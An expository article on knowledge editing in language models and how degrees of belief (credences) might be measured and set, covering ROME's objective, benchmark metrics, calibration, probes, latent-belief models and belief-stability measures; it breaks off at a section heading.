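# Editing Degrees of Belief in Language Models

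## Why an edited triple carries no degree of belief

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model says about a chosen fact without retraining the model from scratch. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its factual knowledge comes from training and is stored in its weights, so nobody can correct a mistaken fact by overwriting an entry, as in a database, and retraining is slow and expensive. Editing methods instead alter the weights, or attach something to the model, to change one fact without changing the others.

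Most model-editing research treats a fact as something the model either has or lacks, but belief generally comes in degrees. A weather forecaster can be 70% sure of rain, and a newspaper report can make a claim more likely without settling it. Language models also give intermediate probabilities to claims, and they can write that they are fairly sure or not sure at all. Someone might want to raise a model's degree of belief in a claim from 40% to 70% because the evidence has improved by that much. The standard methods have no way to specify such a change, partly because of how they represent a fact.

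### From a triple to a prompt and an answer

Editing methods usually operate on triples. A triple (s, r, o) consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that later comparisons routinely include. In the paper's running example, the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" expresses the subject and the relation, and the unedited model continues with "Seattle". The edit keeps the subject and the relation but replaces the object with a new one, o*, which here is Paris.

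An editing request consists of a prompt and a string. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out how much this leaves out. A typical request pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and includes no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person who heard the same claim would want to know who was making it, and would believe it more or less firmly depending on the answer, but an editing method receives only the two pieces of text.

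To carry out the request, ROME treats one feed-forward layer in the middle of the network as a memory that stores vectors ("values") under other vectors ("keys"). First it computes a key for the subject by averaging the layer's activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over texts with random openings. Then it searches for a value vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that position. Finally it changes the layer's weight matrix by the smallest amount, in a least-squares sense, that makes the new key return the new value.

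Nothing in the first or third step requires certainty. The last step would store a vector tuned to give Paris a 70% chance just as readily as one tuned to give it 99%. The certainty comes in at the second step, where the search minimises

L = −log P(o* | prompt) + a penalty for drift.

ROME averages the first term over the random openings. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were before the edit, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after its location is changed to Paris.

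The first term, −log p, has its minimum at p = 1, where p is the probability the model gives Paris. With natural logarithms, the term is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.36 at 0.7, 0.05 at 0.95 and 0 at 1. Its slope is −1/p, which is always negative, so raising p still lowers the term at 70% or 95%. A minimum at 70% would require the formula to contain 0.7 or something that determines it, and it contains neither. Nothing in the formula represents the quality of the evidence either, so a claim from a land survey and a claim from a prank produce the same loss.

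In practice the search stops before P(o*) reaches 1. Meng and colleagues allow ROME at most 20 steps and stop it early once the loss falls to 0.05. For ordinary fine-tuning, their baseline, the threshold is 0.03. Since the drift penalty cannot be negative, a ROME search that reaches its threshold has brought the geometric mean of P(o*) to at least 95%, and the fine-tuning threshold corresponds to about 97%. These thresholds are the same for every fact, so an edited claim's final probability is largely a by-product of the stopping rule.

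Stopping the optimization at a loss of 0.36 would leave Paris near 70% on that prompt, but the objective would not determine where the other 30% goes. It could stay on Seattle, as a person with doubts about the move would want, or it could scatter over other cities and words that are not cities.

ROME is typical in this respect. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, observe that all the current methods they consider rely on a main loss that maximises the likelihood of the new object given the prompt, and differ mostly in how they update the parameters. They also found that an edited model can give the new object a high probability on questions where it cannot be the answer. For example, if an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, "Steve Jobs" still cannot be the answer to which college the founder of Microsoft attended. On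 such questions, the unedited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave the new object an average probability of 0.27%. After a ROME edit, it gave the new object 41.03% and the correct answer 17.96%.

That result suggests that the edit partly created an association between some words in the prompt and the words "Steve Jobs". A person who had become convinced that Jobs founded Microsoft would not name him as a college. Treating all of the high probability after an edit as strength of belief would therefore be a mistake.

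The editing methods that do specify degrees of belief are recent. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) accept several answers with a target probability for each. They point out that the conventional edit is the special case in which one answer has probability one.

### What the standard tests count

Three tests recur across the benchmarks under varying names. Edit success, also called efficacy or reliability, measures whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization, or the paraphrase test, measures whether it also gives that answer when the question is reworded. Locality, or specificity, measures whether its answers about unrelated facts stay the same.

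Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, to test edits. Each record contains a false statement to which the model gives a low probability before the edit. The efficacy score is the share of cases in which the new object's probability, P(o*), exceeds the original object's after the edit. The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on reworded prompts. The locality score uses related subjects, such as other things that really are in Seattle, and is the share of cases in which the original object is still more probable than the new one. On GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ROME scored 100.0% for efficacy, 96.4% for paraphrases and 75.4% for locality. The unedited model scored 78.1% for locality.

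Each of these compares two probabilities, and the score depends only on which is larger. Three edits that move the Space Needle to Paris might leave Paris at 45% and Seattle at 40%, Paris at 70% and Seattle at 20%, or Paris at 99% and Seattle near zero. If the evidence warranted 70% for Paris, only the second edit was right, but all three count as complete successes for efficacy. The same holds for locality. If the probability that a neighbouring building stands in Seattle falls from 90% to 50% while Paris rises to 45%, the building still passes because Seattle is still more likely.

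Other benchmarks discard the probabilities earlier. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, define edit success on factual datasets by whether the model's most probable answer equals the target, and locality by whether the model keeps its original answer. They decided against scoring differences in probability because a higher probability for the target does not guarantee that the model will produce it. This is a sensible reason if the aim is a usable answer, but the resulting score has no measure of degree. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 311,000 entries drawn from Wikidata, goes further. It defines the model as a function from a query to an output and writes all three tests as equations between outputs, which leaves no probability to test. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering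 Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still uses the older comparison, scoring efficacy as the share of cases where the new object is more probable than the old.

Some measures do use the size of a probability. Meng and colleagues also report the average margin between the new object and the old, which for ROME on GPT-2 XL was 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt. A larger margin scores better, so an edit that left Paris at exactly 70% would do worse than one that overshot to 99%. On paraphrases the margin was only 62.7 points. As a benchmark result, this is a shortfall in generalization. It is a more basic problem for reading a degree of belief off the edited model, because support for the same claim varied greatly with its wording.

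A few measures of locality compare whole distributions. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues use a KL divergence between the old and new models for one task, which concerns the sentiment a chatbot expresses on a topic. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) describes editing as updating beliefs and includes similar terms in its editor's training loss, but its reported success and retention rates again depend on the top answer. These terms reward a model for keeping unrelated claims exactly as probable as they were, even though those probabilities may not be the right ones.

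In an example from Hase and colleagues (2021), the edit is "A viper is a vertebrate", and "A viper is venomous" is among the statements that should not change, since neither sentence logically implies the other. Hase and colleagues (2024) treat a very similar case differently. They say that someone who learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should revise their degree of belief that it is venomous, though they concede that it is hard to say by how much. Two statements can be logically independent without being probabilistically independent, so a test based on logical independence can penalise an editor for a revision that the evidence calls for.

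### Credence and the things that measure it

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*. It runs from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Whether language models have credences is disputed, and nobody can observe one directly. Researchers can only measure several quantities that might track it.

The most readily available candidate for a degree of belief is *token probability*, the probability the model gives to an answer's words coming next. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Many papers call this "confidence". In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) defend the connection philosophically, with an account of credence that bases strength of belief solely on next-token probabilities.

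The probability a model gives a token can differ from its degree of belief in the corresponding claim. CounterFact includes a prompt about Tom Hanks's profession with "actor" as the label, but Hase and colleagues (2024) note that a web search lists 13 professions for him. A model that was certain of all 13 would still have to divide its probability among them, so its probability for "actor" would be low even though it didn't doubt any of them. An account of credence based on token probabilities therefore has to be careful about which tokens it uses. The probability of "yes" after "Is Tom Hanks an actor?" avoids this particular problem.

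*Stated confidence* is the degree of certainty expressed in the model's answer, either in a phrase such as "probably" or as a number. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations, the internal vectors it computes while processing text. To build one for truth, they might run the model on many statements they know to be true or false, record the activation vector h for each, and fit weights w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The output for a new claim is its *probe probability*. Meng and colleagues mention the standard worry that probes can be disconnected from the network's behaviour, since a probe may recover information that the model doesn't use when it answers.

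All three quantities are numbers between 0 and 1, or convertible to such numbers, and one can ask of each whether it is *calibrated*, meaning that probability agrees with frequency. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to group size:

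ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

For example, a model might give 100 answers that fall into three confidence groups. Fifty answers have an average confidence of 0.9, and 40 of them are right, so accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. Thirty have an average confidence of 0.7, and 21 are right, so there is no gap. The last twenty have an average confidence of 0.5, and 14 are right, so the gap is 0.2. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the last, but the formula takes absolute values, so these errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

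Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed over a collection of answers, so it doesn't determine the right credence for any one claim. A model that attached 0.7 to every answer and was right 70% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but it could still have the wrong credence in every claim. The frequency of true answers doesn't help with CounterFact either, because its new objects are all false by design. If an edit is meant to give a model 70% credence in a particular claim, that figure has to come from somewhere else, such as a body of evidence or the person who requests the edit.

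### Two channels for one belief

Even if a degree of belief is available, it is unclear what an edit should change. Hase and colleagues (2024) list this among twelve open problems for model editing and illustrate it with the prompt "Beyoncé's last album is". Suppose the model has a credence of 80% that the answer is *Cowboy Carter*. It could express this by giving the title a token probability of 0.8, or by producing, with a probability of nearly 1, the title followed by a remark that it is 80% sure. A reader can see the remark in a single answer, but has to inspect the probabilities or sample many answers to detect the token probability.

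New evidence now justifies 95%. In the usual framework, the editor would aim for a token probability of 0.95 on the title. If the model was using its token probabilities to express credence, this does what the editor wanted, at least on that channel. But the probability of the full sentence is a product,

P(title, then "80% sure") = P(title) × P("80% sure" | title),

and the edit has touched only the first factor. The model remains free to write anything after the title.

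The result is worse if the model was expressing its confidence in words. The title then already had a token probability near 1, so an edit that sets it to 0.95 lowers it, and the model can still add that it is "80% sure". An edit meant to strengthen the belief has slightly lowered the token probability and left the stated confidence unchanged.

Editing the model's stated confidence causes the opposite problem. If an editor trains the model to give, with probability near 1, an answer that names the album *Cowboy Carter* and then says it is 95% sure, the title's token probability also ends up close to 1. This is because the answer begins with the title, so the title must be at least as probable as the whole answer. The model then states 95% confidence while its token probabilities indicate near certainty.

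Moving both channels together, with 0.95 on the title and "95% sure" after it, would be odd because it expresses the same doubt twice. One time in twenty the model would name some other album, and it would then need a suitable confidence for that answer, presumably a very low one. A speaker who reports confidence in words normally gives the best guess every time and says how good it is, whereas token probabilities convey doubt by varying the guess.

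Hase and colleagues (2024) think it is not known whether a model's credence is carried by its token probabilities or by the text it writes, so the problem can't be settled by simply choosing one. Chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. This encourages them to express uncertainty in the text, or to leave it out altogether, and on some benchmarks it also makes the raw token probabilities less calibrated. Models fresh from pretraining may keep their credences in token probabilities while chat models keep theirs in words. Hase and colleagues leave this open, because checking it would require a separate way to tell what a model knows. Their experiments avoid the difficulty by training a small model on an artificial world where Bayes' rule gives the right probabilities.

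This difficulty leaves three questions for experiments to answer. Can we measure a model's credence in a claim from token probabilities, stated confidence or probes, and do these measurements agree? Do existing edits, which push the target's probability towards 1, disturb the model's credence in the edited claim and in claims the edit was not meant to change? Can an editor set a credence to a chosen value, such as 70%, that holds when the question is reworded?

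## Reading a probability from answers and from activations

Forecasting is a convenient setting for comparing the probability a model gives in its answer with the one a probe reads from its activations, because later events show whether each answer was right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning to predict news events. The model receives a question, usually with summaries of five news articles. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is correct. The prompt includes a scoring rule under which an honest probability earns the best expected score.

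### Training a probe on outcomes

The probe predicts whether the forecasting model's answer will turn out to be right. Sarfati and colleagues ran the model once on each training question, and a second language model judged whether the answer matched the real outcome. They trained only the probe, which reads the forecasting model's activations at one layer and outputs a probability p that the answer is right. Its loss is −log p if the answer was right and −log(1 − p) if it was wrong.

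Unlike ROME's loss, this one has a second term that pulls p down. Suppose the probe cannot distinguish between the forecasts in some group, and a fraction q of them are right. Its average loss on the group is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which has slope (p − q)/(p(1 − p)) and therefore reaches its minimum at p = q. If 70% of the forecasts are right, the best output is 0.7. This gives the probe a reason to be calibrated, and the figure of 0.7 comes from the outcomes.

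A forecast runs to thousands of tokens, so the probe must also summarise many activation vectors. Sarfati and colleagues tried a plain average, a weighted average, and a "covariance" probe that records how learned combinations of activations vary together across the text. They tested all 36 layers and chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that reads activations from late in the model's reasoning. The weighted average ranked answers well but was persistently overconfident.

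On 3,020 forecasts (ten attempts at each of 302 test questions), the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with about 75% were right 44% of the time.

The two signals ranked the answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Since AUROC depends only on order, the probe seems to have been no better than the stated confidence at identifying which forecasts would fail, and its advantage was in the scale of its probabilities. A fixed table that converted a stated 93% to 70%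 and a stated 75% to 44% would have removed much of that advantage without using activations.

Sarfati and colleagues included such recalibrated baselines in a separate test on competition mathematics. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe ranked answers better than any other signal. The probe helped more in models without the forecasting training. Its ECE was 0.054 on GLM-4.7-Flash, against 0.287 for stated confidence, and 0.102 on GLM-4.5-Air, against 0.255. The probe also kept a smaller advantage for Eternis-Forecaster on questions from two other news sources.

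### One latent belief behind sixteen answers

A person's degree of belief affects the probability they state, the bets they accept, and the precautions they take. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether something similar holds for language models by checking whether one number per case can account for many different answers.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf), and social-science experiments whose results the models had to predict. Each case had one yes-or-no unknown, and nine models answered 16 separate prompts about it. Three prompts required a probability, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

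Twelve of the decision prompts came in sets of three equivalent prompts. In one prompt, the rule is to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%. In another, a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary screening. A third offers a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Anyone maximising their expected score should say yes to all three at the same probabilities.

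The statistical model gives each case a latent belief z between 0 and 1. "Latent" means that nobody observes z directly and the researchers have to infer it from the answers. It treats the stated probability as a noisy reading of z, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is z. For decision j,

log-odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × (log-odds of z), with β_j > 0,

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log-odds of z equal −α_j/β_j, so this point is its effective threshold, and β_j determines how sharply its behaviour changes there. With a threshold of 20% and β_j = 3, for example, a model would screen a patient about 83% of the time if z were 0.3 and about 8% of the time if z were 0.1.

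The formula treats the 16 answers as independent once z is fixed, so any agreement between them must come from that one number. The condition β_j > 0 means that a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that some restrictions like these are necessary because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, so attributing beliefs without constraints explains nothing.

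Smolin and Wilder fitted the parameters on one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models did much worse. Allowing two latent numbers per case instead of one, or a more flexible curve between z and the decisions, didn't improve the predictions.

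They also measured how much of this predictive power survives if the only evidence about z is a single stated probability. The ratio they used is

(C_one − 0.5) / (C_all − 0.5),

where C_one is the concordance from the stated probability alone and C_all is the concordance from all the answers except the one they were predicting. If C_all were 0.90 and C_one were 0.87, for instance, the ratio would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. For the best models it was over 90%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to check an edit, since one question about the edited claim might measure a capable model's belief almost as well as sixteen.

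The ratio concerns ordering, though, so it cannot show whether the stated number is at the right level. By definition, the stated probability equals z on average, so a model that inflated all its reports would have a higher z. The inflation would appear as a mismatch between the model's effective thresholds and the ones in the prompts. Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder plot, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to following the thresholds it was given. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing, so for them "70%" meant different things in different contexts.

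Some of the coherence may also come from the prompts, which ask the model to reason in writing before it answers. A capable model can estimate a probability in its reasoning and compare it with the threshold. It would then behave consistently even if it held no probability before it started writing.

The reasoning a model writes before answering affects the probability it gives. For two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning about the same case, then five probabilities after each. About half of the variation in probability within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues found that suppressing a larger forecaster's reasoning hardly changed its average confidence on each question. The two results are compatible because individual runs can vary widely around a stable average. An editor who wants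 a credence of 70% would have to decide whether that figure applies to the average or to each run.

### Correctness and credence

The latent belief z depends on what the model says and chooses, while the forecasting probe's output depends on whether the model was right, so the two can differ a lot. Suppose a model is 95% sure of every court venue it names and bets accordingly, but only 60% of its answers are right. A probe trained to predict correctness on such questions would output about 0.6, which is calibrated but 35 percentage points below the model's own credence.

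To predict errors, a probe only needs activations that contain some clue to them. An examiner who learned that untidy handwriting tends to go with wrong answers could use it to predict a student's marks, but the prediction wouldn't measure the student's confidence. Sarfati and colleagues found one sign that their probes can use such clues. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned or answered, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The activations at that point are the same for all ten attempts at a question, so the probe gives every answer to it the same number. That number can help predict which questions the model tends to get right, but it cannot be a credence in one answer over another.

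The prompts also contained a strong clue to whether the forecaster would be right. It was right at least 86% of the time when the news articles contained the correct answer, and at most 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe that could detect whether the articles contained the answer would predict correctness quite well.

Sarfati and colleagues interpret their results more generously, and describe the overconfidence as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they removed a genuine news article or inserted a misleading one, then compared the change in the stated probability with the change in the probe's output. Over 1,792 cases, the sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.565, and their directions agreed 84% of the time. The probe's output usually moved in the right direction even when the written reasoning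 showed no sign of the change. So the probe picks up something that responds to evidence much as the stated forecast does. But losing a helpful article also makes the model more likely to be wrong, so a probe that only predicted errors would move in the same direction.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity in artificial settings by training a probe on known probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. Linear probes fit these probabilities well from the activations of ordinary language models, and far better than they fit shuffled or random values. The probes' targets are the degrees of belief of an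 ideal reasoner, which might differ from the model's own. Nobody has a similar list of correct probabilities for everyday claims.

Probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones may be tracking plausibility instead. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters such as Darwin. The model adopted the right identity in 98% of tests. But a truth probe's scores barely rose for false claims that the characters would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether. The increase was 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. The probe evidently measures something more stable than the model's current output.

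Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their probes could be tracking how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than belief. One of their results fits this explanation. Historical falsehoods scored 0.43 after the fine-tuning, which had apparently raised them by only 0.05, so they must have scored well above ordinary falsehoods before it. A claim that educated people once believed and wrote about at length may be more plausible to the model than an arbitrary false one.

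A model trained to report confidence might learn the shortcut of reporting how consistently it gives the same answer. Consistency is a good guide to accuracy as long as the model's mistakes are random, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would report high confidence in it. The forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues provides limited evidence against the simplest version of this shortcut. They raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 0.2 to 2.0. The share of attempts that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but average stated confidence stayed near 50%. The model therefore wasn't reporting how often its sampled answers agreed, but at a fixed temperature its confidence could still be higher on questions it answers more consistently.

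### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because they doubt its behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. Bets, for example, may not reveal what a model believes, because it can't collect winnings and there is little reason to think it would want them.

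The results for capable models give some reason to question that doubt. But z summarises behaviour, so strictly speaking it cannot satisfy conditions on internal states. We can still ask how well it satisfies analogous conditions.

*Accuracy* requires the values decoded from the state to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein measure this with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. They want the test to use settled facts rather than future events, so the forecasting probe meets the condition only loosely, in that its numbers accurately reflect the forecaster's rate of success. The latent belief z doesn't have to be accurate, since a model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could fit the formula just as well.

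Requiring accuracy doesn't rule out edited facts as beliefs, even though most edited facts in experiments are false. Researchers use accuracy on settled facts only to identify the state, and they can then use that state to look for false beliefs.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it has identified a belief, because other properties coincide with truth in any usable dataset. The probe might detect what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested a published truth-probing method on sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included some other negated sentences.

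*Coherence* is meant to catch such failures. Credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, rewording a claim should not change its credence, and the same method should work for combinations such as "A and B" (researchers have also begun to use probes to read conditional probabilities). The latent belief meets part of this standard because it is consistent across differently worded prompts, but the 16 prompts include no negations or conjunctions. A natural test for the forecasting probe would use rival answers. If the model names one winner of an election in one run and a different winner in another, the two probe probabilities should add up to no more than 1, which good calibration doesn't guarantee.

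*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. The forecasting probe was less well calibrated on questions from Al Jazeera, where its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140, although stated confidence did even worse. Sarfati and colleagues trained separate probes for mathematics. Smolin and Wilder's behavioural results are stronger. They fitted a shared version of their formula on two domains, applied it unchanged to the third, and still predicted the most capable models' decisions with high accuracy.

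*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* summarises a similar distinction that Chalmers makes. On one principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, and on another, it represents whatever the system uses it for. The state that the forecasting probe reads satisfies the first principle, since it reliably correlates with correctness. Testing the second requires changing the activations directly, as other researchers have done with confidence signals. Changing the news articles alters the whole input, so it can't show whether the forecaster relies on the state that the probe reads.

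The latent belief predicts decisions, as a belief in use should, but small models may not connect probabilities with decisions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether it would give the answer or abstain under a stated threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Even a very gradual response centred on the right thresholds would have scored about 0.2. The prompt supplied the probability, so the models can't have failed because they didn't know how sure to be. An edit could therefore give a small model exactly the right stated probability and still change almost none of the decisions that should depend on it.

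Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested probes against all four conditions. In large models, the probes were sensitive to truth, and adding the probe's direction to the activations reliably changed later behaviour. Training probes on varied data also produced directions that were consistent across domains. Coherence was only moderate. This may be the most troublesome shortfall for someone trying to set a credence to 70%, because there is no single value to set if the reading changes with the wording.

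### Recalling a fact and judging it true

A model may not have a single internal state that serves as its belief about a claim. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Anthropic found two unconnected mechanisms in its model Claude, one for knowing that bananas are yellow and one for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compared looking for the model's real opinion to asking what a book really thinks when one page prefers pizza and another pasta.

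This short, second-hand account gives one example and no figures, so it can't show how general the separation is. It also doesn't contradict the finding that one latent number explains many answers. Smolin and Wilder's models had to weigh evidence in the prompt, such as a patient's age and medical history, whereas the banana example concerns a fact stored during training, and edited facts are also stored in the model.

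If other models have the same separation, it would matter for editing. ROME's prompts test recall. An edit could raise the probability of "Paris" to 99% on such a prompt and still leave the model giving only 41% to "true" when asked whether the Space Needle is in Paris. The two readings would average 70%, but the model would not be 70% confident by either measure.

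## Two beliefs with the same probability can differ in stability

New information could change two credences of 70% by very different amounts, even if every way of reading them agreed on that number. One newspaper report might make someone 70% sure that a museum has sold a painting, and years of punctuality records might make them 70% sure that a train will be on time. If the newspaper retracted its report, the first credence would fall sharply, but one late train would hardly change the second.

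In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) try to measure this difference inside language models. In their example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. "Oslo is in Norway" is then the more fragile belief, because a rival claim remains plausible.

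The idea comes from philosophy. According to the Lockean thesis, believing a claim means having a high enough credence in it. Under Hannes Leitgeb's "Humean thesis", which *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) discusses, the claim's probability must also stay high when the person conditions on any claim they do not disbelieve.

### From a probe to a stability score

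Dies and colleagues first sort claims with a probe that has three outputs instead of the usual two. They trained it on true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", on which a model should suspend judgement. For a new claim, the probe gives probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither" that add up to 1. They count the model as believing the claim if "true" is the most probable, rejecting it if "false" is, and suspending judgement if "neither" is.

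They then set a threshold t, the lowest probability of "true" among the claims that count as beliefs. With three outputs, "true" can be the most likely output with a probability just over one third, and the thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557 depending on the model and the subject. Since t is a minimum, one borderline belief determines the threshold for all the others.

Next, they pair each belief P with every other claim x that the model does not reject, whether it believes x or suspends judgement. They run the sentence "Given x, P." through the model and apply a second probe, trained on sentences of this form. Its probability of "true" serves as an estimate of Pr(P | x), the probability of P given x. The stability of P is the share of these claims under which P stays above the threshold:

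γ(P) = (number of claims x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x).

A small example with invented numbers shows how two equally probable claims can differ in stability. Suppose the probe gives 0.90 to both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", and 0.55 to "Surat is in India". These three claims are the model's only beliefs, so the threshold is 0.55. The model also suspends judgement on "Oslo is in Sweden" and on the claim about Norminsk.

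| Claim x | "Paris is in France" given x | "Oslo is in Norway" given x |
|---|---|---|
| The other 0.90 claim | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Surat is in India | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Stability | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Leitgeb's condition is all-or-nothing, so the Oslo claim would fail it. The graded score distinguishes a belief that falls below the threshold in one context from one that does so in nearly all contexts.

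### What probability leaves unexplained

Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 open chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The claims were about where cities are, which conditions drugs treat, and what words mean. In each domain, a model had about 600 to 715 beliefs and about 1,000 to 1,600 claims that it did not reject, which gave roughly 700,000 to a million pairs.

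Dies and colleagues tested how well a belief's probability predicts its stability. They fitted a smooth curve from probability to stability and used it to predict the stability of held-out beliefs. The median R² across models, where R² is the share of variation that the predictions account for, was 0.46 for cities, 0.39 for drugs and 0.47 for words, so probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in stability.

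The rest could be measurement noise. To test this, Dies and colleagues calculated each belief's residual, its measured stability minus the stability the curve predicted, and compared residuals between models. Independent noise in each model would not make the residuals agree, but 99.0% of the correlations between pairs of models were positive, with medians of 0.23 for cities, 0.30 for drugs and 0.31 for words. Different models therefore tended, modestly, to have less stable readings than predicted on the same claims.

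As Dies and colleagues acknowledge, that agreement may only reflect a shared difficulty in measuring particular sentences. All the models received the same sentences, and all the probes were trained on the same labels by the same procedure. A long or unusual drug name might blur the activations in every model and make the probe's output erratic, whatever the model's other beliefs. The correlations can't distinguish this effect from a shared structure of belief.

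### Do the probabilities fit together?

The two probes are trained separately, so their outputs may be inconsistent. Dies and colleagues checked whether the readings for P, for x and for "Given x, P" were coherent. P and x can each be true, false or neither, which makes nine combinations. The readings are coherent if some assignment of probabilities to these combinations would produce all three.

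Whether beliefs are coherent depends on when a conditional is true. Dies and colleagues use a rule that gives "Given x, P" the truth value of P unless x is false, in which case the conditional is neither true nor false. It is therefore true only when P is true and x is not false, so its probability of being true cannot exceed that of P. The coherence test consists of this inequality and three similar ones.

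In every model and domain, at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four inequalities exactly. But most of the violations were small. Making a pair coherent would typically mean changing each of its nine probabilities by about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words.

Small adjustments can still matter, since stability depends on which side of a threshold each reading falls. The test also covers only two claims at a time, so it may miss inconsistencies among three or more. If a model assigned a 40% probability to each of three candidates winning the same election, any two of those probabilities would be compatible, but all three would add up to 120%.

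### Conditional credence or the effect of another sentence?

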